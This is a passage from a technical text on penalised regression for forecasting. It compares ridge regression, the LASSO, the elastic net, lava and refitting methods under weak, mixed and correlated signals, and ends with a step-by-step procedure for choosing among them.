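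Both the clinical and the economic evidence support ridge regression as a safe choice in small samples, but the clinical evidence gives less reason to avoid the LASSO. The LASSO's heavy losses in the economic data occurred when the number of predictors was close to or above the number of observations. The clinical data had only nine predictors for 128 patients, so the LASSO had few useless coefficients to keep by mistake.

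## Mixed signals, correlated predictors and choosing the penalty from data

Many of the comparisons so far assumed ideal penalties, uncorrelated predictors, or predictors that were all weak. Forecasters usually have correlated predictors, often a few strong ones among many weak ones, and must estimate the penalty from the sample they are fitting.

### Choosing the ridge penalty

K-fold cross-validation splits the sample into K folds, usually five or ten. For each candidate penalty, the forecaster fits the model K times, each time leaving out one fold and forecasting it. The forecaster then refits the model on the whole sample, using the penalty with the smallest average squared error. For uncorrelated predictors, the best ridge penalty, p/SNR, does not depend on the sample size n, so a penalty that works well for nine tenths of the sample also works well for all of it.

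Chernozhukov and colleagues point out that statisticians fully understand this final refit only in some problems, and that averaging the K fitted models has firmer guarantees. They also warn that any centring or scaling of held-out data must use the training data's means and variances, because otherwise information leaks between the two.

As the SNR shrinks, the best ridge penalty grows without limit, so no fixed range of candidates will always contain it. Shen and Xiu prove that K-fold cross-validation still works in their weak-signal model if the range has no upper end, even when the forecaster doesn't know the signal strength. In large samples, the ratio of the chosen penalty to the best one tends to 1, and ridge regression achieves the full gain over the zero forecast, measured on the scale of (n/p) × SNR². The theorem assumes independent observations, noise of constant variance and a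 limit on how fast the share of useful predictors can shrink toward zero.

To choose the ridge penalty reliably from data, n × SNR has to be large compared with √p. With uncorrelated predictors, choosing the penalty amounts to estimating A, which has a standard error of about √((2 + 4A)/p), as in the clinical example. With 500 observations, 300 predictors and a population R-squared of 5%, A and its standard error are both 0.088. The estimate of A is then negative in about one sample in six, which gives the zero forecast. In Shen and Xiu's simulations at this R-squared, cross-validated ridge regression returned the zero forecast in 9% to 10% of samples. If other sources of noise are ignored, the same calculation gives a median gain of about 55% of the ideal one, close to the half that Shen and Xiu found. With 1,500 observations, A would be 0.26, about 2.6 standard errors from zero.

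Generalised cross-validation needs only one fit per candidate penalty. It divides the average in-sample squared error by (1 − d/n)², where d is the effective degrees of freedom of the ridge fit and n is the sample size. Shinkyu proved in January 2026 that the result converges to the true forecast error at every candidate penalty at once, even if the relation between predictors and outcome is slightly nonlinear. In large samples, the chosen penalty is therefore as good as the best candidate.

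That theorem does not cover vanishing signals, because it needs a fixed upper limit on the penalty and because the gain over the zero forecast can be smaller than the remaining error in the estimated forecast error. The limit can matter in practice. Shinkyu's simulations, which have an SNR of 10, search penalties up to 5n, or 2,500 with 500 observations. The best penalty in the example above is about 5,700. At 2,500, ridge regression keeps 17% of each estimate and does slightly worse than the zero forecast, so a search that stops there would hide the fact that ridge regression can help on these data.

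When data are persistent, a randomly held-out month shares part of its noise with the months on either side, which remain in the training folds, so random folds can favour too light a penalty. Holding out blocks of neighbouring months, or forecasting later periods from earlier ones, reduces the problem. Erring toward a heavier penalty is also safer, because a ridge penalty that is too light raises forecast error far more than one that is too heavy.

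### Why the tuned LASSO is often empty

In Shen and Xiu's weak-signal simulations, cross-validation often left the LASSO with no predictors. Any penalty large enough to drop every predictor gives the same empty model and the same held-out error. Just below that level, the predictors with the largest estimates enter. When signals are weak and sparse, most of these predictors are useless, so the held-out error tends to rise as soon as they enter, and cross-validation selects the empty model.

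A LASSO that selects no predictors is therefore a useful sign that the predictors are weak. This never happened in 1,000 samples from the one strong design that Shen and Xiu simulated, which had a population R-squared of 50%. But it is almost no guide to sparsity, because in the weak designs it was nearly as common with a fifth of the coefficients nonzero (36% of samples) as with four fifths (40%). It also doesn't mean that the outcome is unpredictable, since ridge regression usually beat the zero forecast in both of those designs.

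A LASSO can keep some predictors even when the signal is weak. Shen and Xiu suggest also comparing its forecasts on new data with the zero forecast. If the LASSO does worse, the signal is probably weak.

### Strong predictors among weak ones

Suppose that the forecaster knows in advance which few predictors are strong. These might be recent values of the outcome or variables that theory singles out. Shen and Xiu analyse a method that leaves these coefficients unpenalised and applies the ridge penalty to all the others. It takes three steps:

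1. Regress the outcome, and each of the other predictors, on the strong predictors by least squares, and keep the residuals.
2. Run ridge regression of the outcome's residuals on the predictors' residuals.
3. Subtract the ridge forecast from the outcome and regress what is left on the strong predictors, which gives their final coefficients.

They prove that this method improves on least squares with the strong predictors alone by the same amount, to leading order, as ridge regression improves on the zero forecast when every predictor is weak. Estimating the strong coefficients adds about the same error to both models, so that error cancels in the comparison. The number of strong predictors must be small relative to n²SNR/p, where the SNR counts only the weak predictors. With 500 observations, 300 weak predictors and an SNR of 0.053, that quantity is 44, so a few strong predictors are acceptable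 but 40 would be too many.

The theorem takes the list of strong predictors as given, and Shen and Xiu leave open how to choose it from the data. A forecaster who leaves the predictors with the largest estimates unpenalised has the same problem as selection methods, because some of those estimates are mostly noise.

Three other methods do not need the list. The elastic net minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ xᵢⱼβⱼ)² + λ₁ Σⱼ |βⱼ| + λ₂ Σⱼ βⱼ².

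With uncorrelated predictors, the elastic net soft-thresholds each estimate and then shrinks it further, so strong coefficients are shrunk twice. It helps at medium signal strength, where a version of it is nearly minimax optimal.

The relaxed LASSO takes a weighted average of the LASSO coefficients and the coefficients from a least-squares refit on the predictors the LASSO keeps. The weight on the refit is a second tuning parameter. A weight of zero gives the LASSO, and a weight of one removes all shrinkage from the kept predictors.

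Chernozhukov, Hansen and Liao (2015), in *A lava attack on the recovery of sums*, proposed a method for coefficients that are neither sparse nor dense. Lava writes each coefficient as a sum, bⱼ + dⱼ, and minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ xᵢⱼ(bⱼ + dⱼ))² + λ₂ Σⱼ bⱼ² + λ₁ Σⱼ |dⱼ|.

The squared penalty spreads small values over all the bs, while the absolute-value penalty sets most of the ds to zero. The data do not determine how a coefficient divides into its two parts, but the forecast depends only on their sum. With uncorrelated predictors, lava multiplies small estimates by a constant, as ridge regression does, and subtracts a fixed amount from large ones, as the LASSO does. This is the reverse of the elastic net, which treats large estimates more like ridge regression. Lava includes ridge regression and the LASSO as special cases, so with ideal penalties it does no worse than either.

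The next table applies the one-coefficient arithmetic to two mixtures of 300 uncorrelated predictors. In both, the weak predictors have a z of 0.5. Each figure is the average risk per coefficient with ideal tuning, scaled so that least squares has a risk of 1.

| Method | 1 predictor at z = 30, 299 weak | 15 predictors at z = 4, 285 weak |
|---|---|---|
| Zero forecast | 3.25 | 1.04 |
| Ridge | 0.76 | 0.51 |
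| LASSO | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Elastic net | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Relaxed LASSO | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Lava | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Least squares on the strong predictors, ridge on the rest | 0.20 | 0.24 |

Ridge regression does badly in both mixtures, while the LASSO handles the strong predictors but gains almost nothing from the weak ones. Lava does better than both, though only slightly better than the LASSO in the second mixture. With a z of 4, the strong estimates are too close to the noise for any cutoff to separate them cleanly. A forecaster who knows which 15 predictors are strong does much better than any method that has to find them.

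The first mixture has the strength that Chernozhukov, Hansen and Liao used in their simulations. They generated 100 observations with 200 predictors and a noise variance of 1. One predictor had a coefficient of 3, so its z was 30. They raised the other 199 coefficients together from zero and set all the penalties by five-fold cross-validation. They ran 100 repetitions and measured error at the 100 observations used for fitting. Lava predicted about as well as the LASSO when the small coefficients were near zero, about as well as ridge regression when they were large, and better than both in between. The results were similar when the predictors shared three common factors.

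All of those designs had at least one strong predictor. If every predictor is weak, lava works best when it reduces to ridge regression, and its second penalty is one more quantity to estimate from noisy data.

### Undoing the LASSO's shrinkage

Refitting works when the predictors that the LASSO keeps are strong. Chernozhukov and colleagues illustrate this in their textbook with 300 observations and 1,000 predictors whose coefficients fall as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The first four have z values of about 17, 4.3, 1.9 and 1.1. The LASSO kept only the first two, and a least-squares refit then estimated the large coefficients almost perfectly. They add that a forecaster who refits should cross-validate the LASSO and the refit together, because the refit needs a different penalty from the LASSO alone.

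Liu (2026), in *Prediction Suboptimality of the Lasso in Sparse Linear Regression*, studies a gentler correction, which runs a ridge regression on the predictors that the LASSO keeps and penalises departures from the LASSO's coefficients instead of from zero. A light penalty gives nearly the full least-squares refit, and a heavy one leaves the LASSO almost unchanged. Liu proves a lower bound on the forecast improvement, and this bound is positive when the LASSO's penalty is large relative to the noise in the kept predictors' coefficient estimates.

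The case of uncorrelated predictors shows when the correction helps. Let t be the LASSO's threshold, e the noise in a kept estimate and a the amount the correction adds back. For a positive estimate, the squared error changes from (e − t)² to (e − t + a)², which is smaller only if e is below t − a/2. A useless predictor enters the model only if its noise exceeds t, so the correction always increases its error. A useful predictor with a z of 4 has noise above a threshold of 2 in only about 2% of samples, so the correction usually helps. The correction therefore improves forecasts when most of the kept predictors are strong, and does nothing when the LASSO keeps none. This agrees with the biobank result for height, where refitting made the forecast worse.

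The penalty formula mentioned earlier, which excludes all the useless predictors in about 95% of samples, is designed for p independent noise estimates. If many predictors are near-copies of one another, their noise overlaps and the largest estimate is smaller, so the formula sets the penalty too high. Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend simulating the noise with the actual predictors, which can lower the penalty considerably.

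### Correlated predictors

Principal components give the clearest view of how ridge regression treats correlated predictors. Let dₖ² be the sum of squares of the kth component over the sample, which is n times its variance. Least squares forecasts the outcome by adding up the contributions of all the components. Ridge regression adds up the same contributions after multiplying each by

dₖ² / (dₖ² + λ).

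This factor is the reason that ridge regression shrinks the low-variance components most.

Suppose there are 500 observations of 300 predictors, and every pair of predictors has a correlation of 0.1. The first component, which is proportional to the sum of the predictors, has a variance of 30.9, and each of the others has a variance of 0.9. With a penalty of 5,700, ridge regression keeps 73% of the first component's contribution and 7% of each of the others. If the population R-squared is 5%, the out-of-sample R-squared is about 4% when the whole signal lies in the first component and about 0.3% when it lies in one of the others. Even a correlation of 0.1 can thus make a weak signal much easier for ridge to exploit, if the signal lies in the first component.

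The best ridge penalty also depends on which principal components carry the signal. In *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, Timmermans and Alvarez (2026) write this penalty as the noise variance divided by a weighted average of the squared coefficients on the components. The weights depend on the penalty itself, and a heavy penalty shifts them towards the high-variance components, so signals in those components need a lighter penalty. Timmermans and Alvarez solve the equation by iteration, starting with rough estimates of the coefficients and noise from a preliminary ridge fit. This takes one or two extra fits instead of cross-validation, and in their tests the resulting penalty was close to the best possible one. They tested the method only on synthetic data, and their proof that the iteration converges requires low noise, so it does not cover weak signals.

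The LASSO often keeps only one of two highly correlated predictors, and it can be the wrong one. Take two standardised predictors with a correlation of 0.99, of which only the first has an effect, with a z of 5 when estimated alone. Replacing one with the other hardly changes the forecast. For a given sum of the two coefficients, the squared penalty is smallest when they are equal, so ridge regression splits the weight between them. With 500 observations and a penalty of 100, its average coefficients are 2.4 and 2.2 in standard-error units. The absolute-value penalty is the same for any split between two positive coefficients, so small differences in the sample determine which predictors the LASSO keeps. With a threshold of 2, it keeps only the right predictor in about 56% of samples, only the wrong one in 29%, and both in the rest.

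The forecast hardly suffers, since the wrong predictor carries 98% of the right one's signal, but the list of selected predictors is unreliable. Chernozhukov and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a useless predictor correlates with several useful ones and is selected while all the useful ones are left out. The elastic net avoids arbitrary choices between near-copies because its squared penalty is lower when they share the weight.

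The LASSO can outperform ridge regression even when the signal lies in high-variance directions. *Sharp convergence rate of the estimation error of LASSO* (Lecué and Shang, 2026) studies uncorrelated predictors whose variances decline steadily, with more predictors than observations and a signal that need not be sparse. If the signal is concentrated strongly enough in the high-variance predictors, the LASSO's error falls faster than ridge regression's as the sample size n grows. In one such case, where the jth predictor's variance is proportional to 1/j, the LASSO's error shrinks like n^(−0.80) and ridge regression's like n^(−0.67). Ridge regression shrinks even the best-measured coefficients by a percentage, whereas the LASSO subtracts a fixed amount. The result describes rates in large samples at a fixed signal-to-noise ratio, so it does not conflict with the weak-signal theory.

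### Coding and scaling

Recoding the predictors without losing information leaves least squares forecasts unchanged, but it can change the forecasts of penalised methods. Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2023), in *The Fragility of Sparsity*, give an example in which the sample is aged 20 to 69 and the outcome takes one value for people under 45 and another for people 45 and over. If a researcher uses an indicator for each year of age except 20, the 25 indicators from 45 to 69 have nonzero coefficients, and the problem looks dense. If the researcher instead uses indicators for being at least 21, at least 22 and so on, only the one for being at least 45 has a nonzero coefficient, and the problem looks sparse. The LASSO will give different forecasts in the two cases.

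Few ways of coding the predictors give sparse coefficients. Kolesár and colleagues start from a model with one nonzero coefficient and randomly rotate the predictors, so that each new predictor is a weighted sum of the old ones. The chance that the new coefficients are even approximately sparse is of the order p^(−p/4), where p is the number of predictors. This quantity is below one in 10²¹ for 50 predictors or more.

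They also measured the effect in published work, including the study of abortion and crime that supplied the murder data discussed earlier. Some of that study's control variables are redundant, and there are about three trillion ways to choose which to drop. Least squares gives the same estimate for every choice, but the LASSO-based estimates of the effect of abortion moved by 1.2 to 1.9 standard errors depending on the choice. Subtracting different constants from the controls before squaring them and multiplying them together moved the estimate for violent crime from −0.24 to +0.11. Of the 47 papers they surveyed, 76% did not describe in the text how the controls were coded.

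These results concern estimates of one causal effect, but the dependence on coding also applies to forecasting. Kolesár and colleagues recommend least squares unless the number of controls is close to or above the number of observations. That advice does not apply to forecasting, where least squares on many weak predictors can do far worse than the zero forecast.

Ridge regression has the same problem in a milder form. Rotating the predictors leaves its forecasts unchanged, because a rotation preserves the sum of squared coefficients, but other changes of coding can alter them. For example, with an indicator for each year of age, ridge regression pulls the estimate for every age toward that of the omitted age, while with the "at least" indicators it penalises jumps between neighbouring ages and gives a smoother curve.

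Scaling affects ridge regression more than the LASSO. Doubling the values of a predictor halves its coefficient, which halves the LASSO's penalty on it but cuts ridge regression's to a quarter. Rescaling predictors to equal variances is a sensible default when the units are arbitrary, but it discards information when the variances are informative, as in Lecué and Shang's example, where the signal lies in the high-variance predictors. A forecaster with good reason to expect some predictors to matter more can scale them up.

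### A working procedure

1. Choose the benchmark. Put in the intercept, recent values of the outcome and any predictor that theory or earlier data mark as strong, and estimate it by least squares. A zero forecast for the residuals then means relying on the benchmark alone.

2. Estimate the strength of the remaining predictors. Regress the residuals on each predictor separately, after removing the benchmark variables from it, and divide each estimate by its standard error. The average square of these ratios, minus 1, estimates A, and correlation among the predictors makes its standard error larger than the formula above. With a few hundred predictors, several ratios beyond 4 or 5 favour the LASSO or lava. A positive A with no ratio that stands out favours ridge regression. If A is within a standard error or so of zero, expect little from any method.

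3. Fit ridge regression, the LASSO and the elastic net to the residuals, after scaling the predictors. Choose the penalties by cross-validation, with a range that extends far enough to reproduce the zero forecast. For time series, keep the folds in blocks or use only past data. Note whether the LASSO comes back empty.

4. Compare the forecasts with zero on data that played no part in the earlier steps. Chernozhukov and colleagues advise choosing the method that forecasts best on such a test set, which is sound when the set is large enough. For a small gain g on N new observations, the standard error used earlier is about 2√(g/N). With a gain of 0.4% and 200 test observations, that is 0.9 percentage points, more than twice the gain itself. Detecting a gain of 0.4% at two standard errors takes about 4,000 observations.

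5. Judge the gap between two methods separately. Its standard error is about 2r/√N, where r is the typical difference between their forecasts as a fraction of the outcome's standard deviation. If the ridge and LASSO forecasts typically differ by 5% of a standard deviation, 200 test observations give a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. When the gap is smaller than about two standard errors, the test set cannot rank the methods, and the strengths estimated in step 2 are the better guide. If those are also unclear, ridge regression with a heavy penalty risks little.
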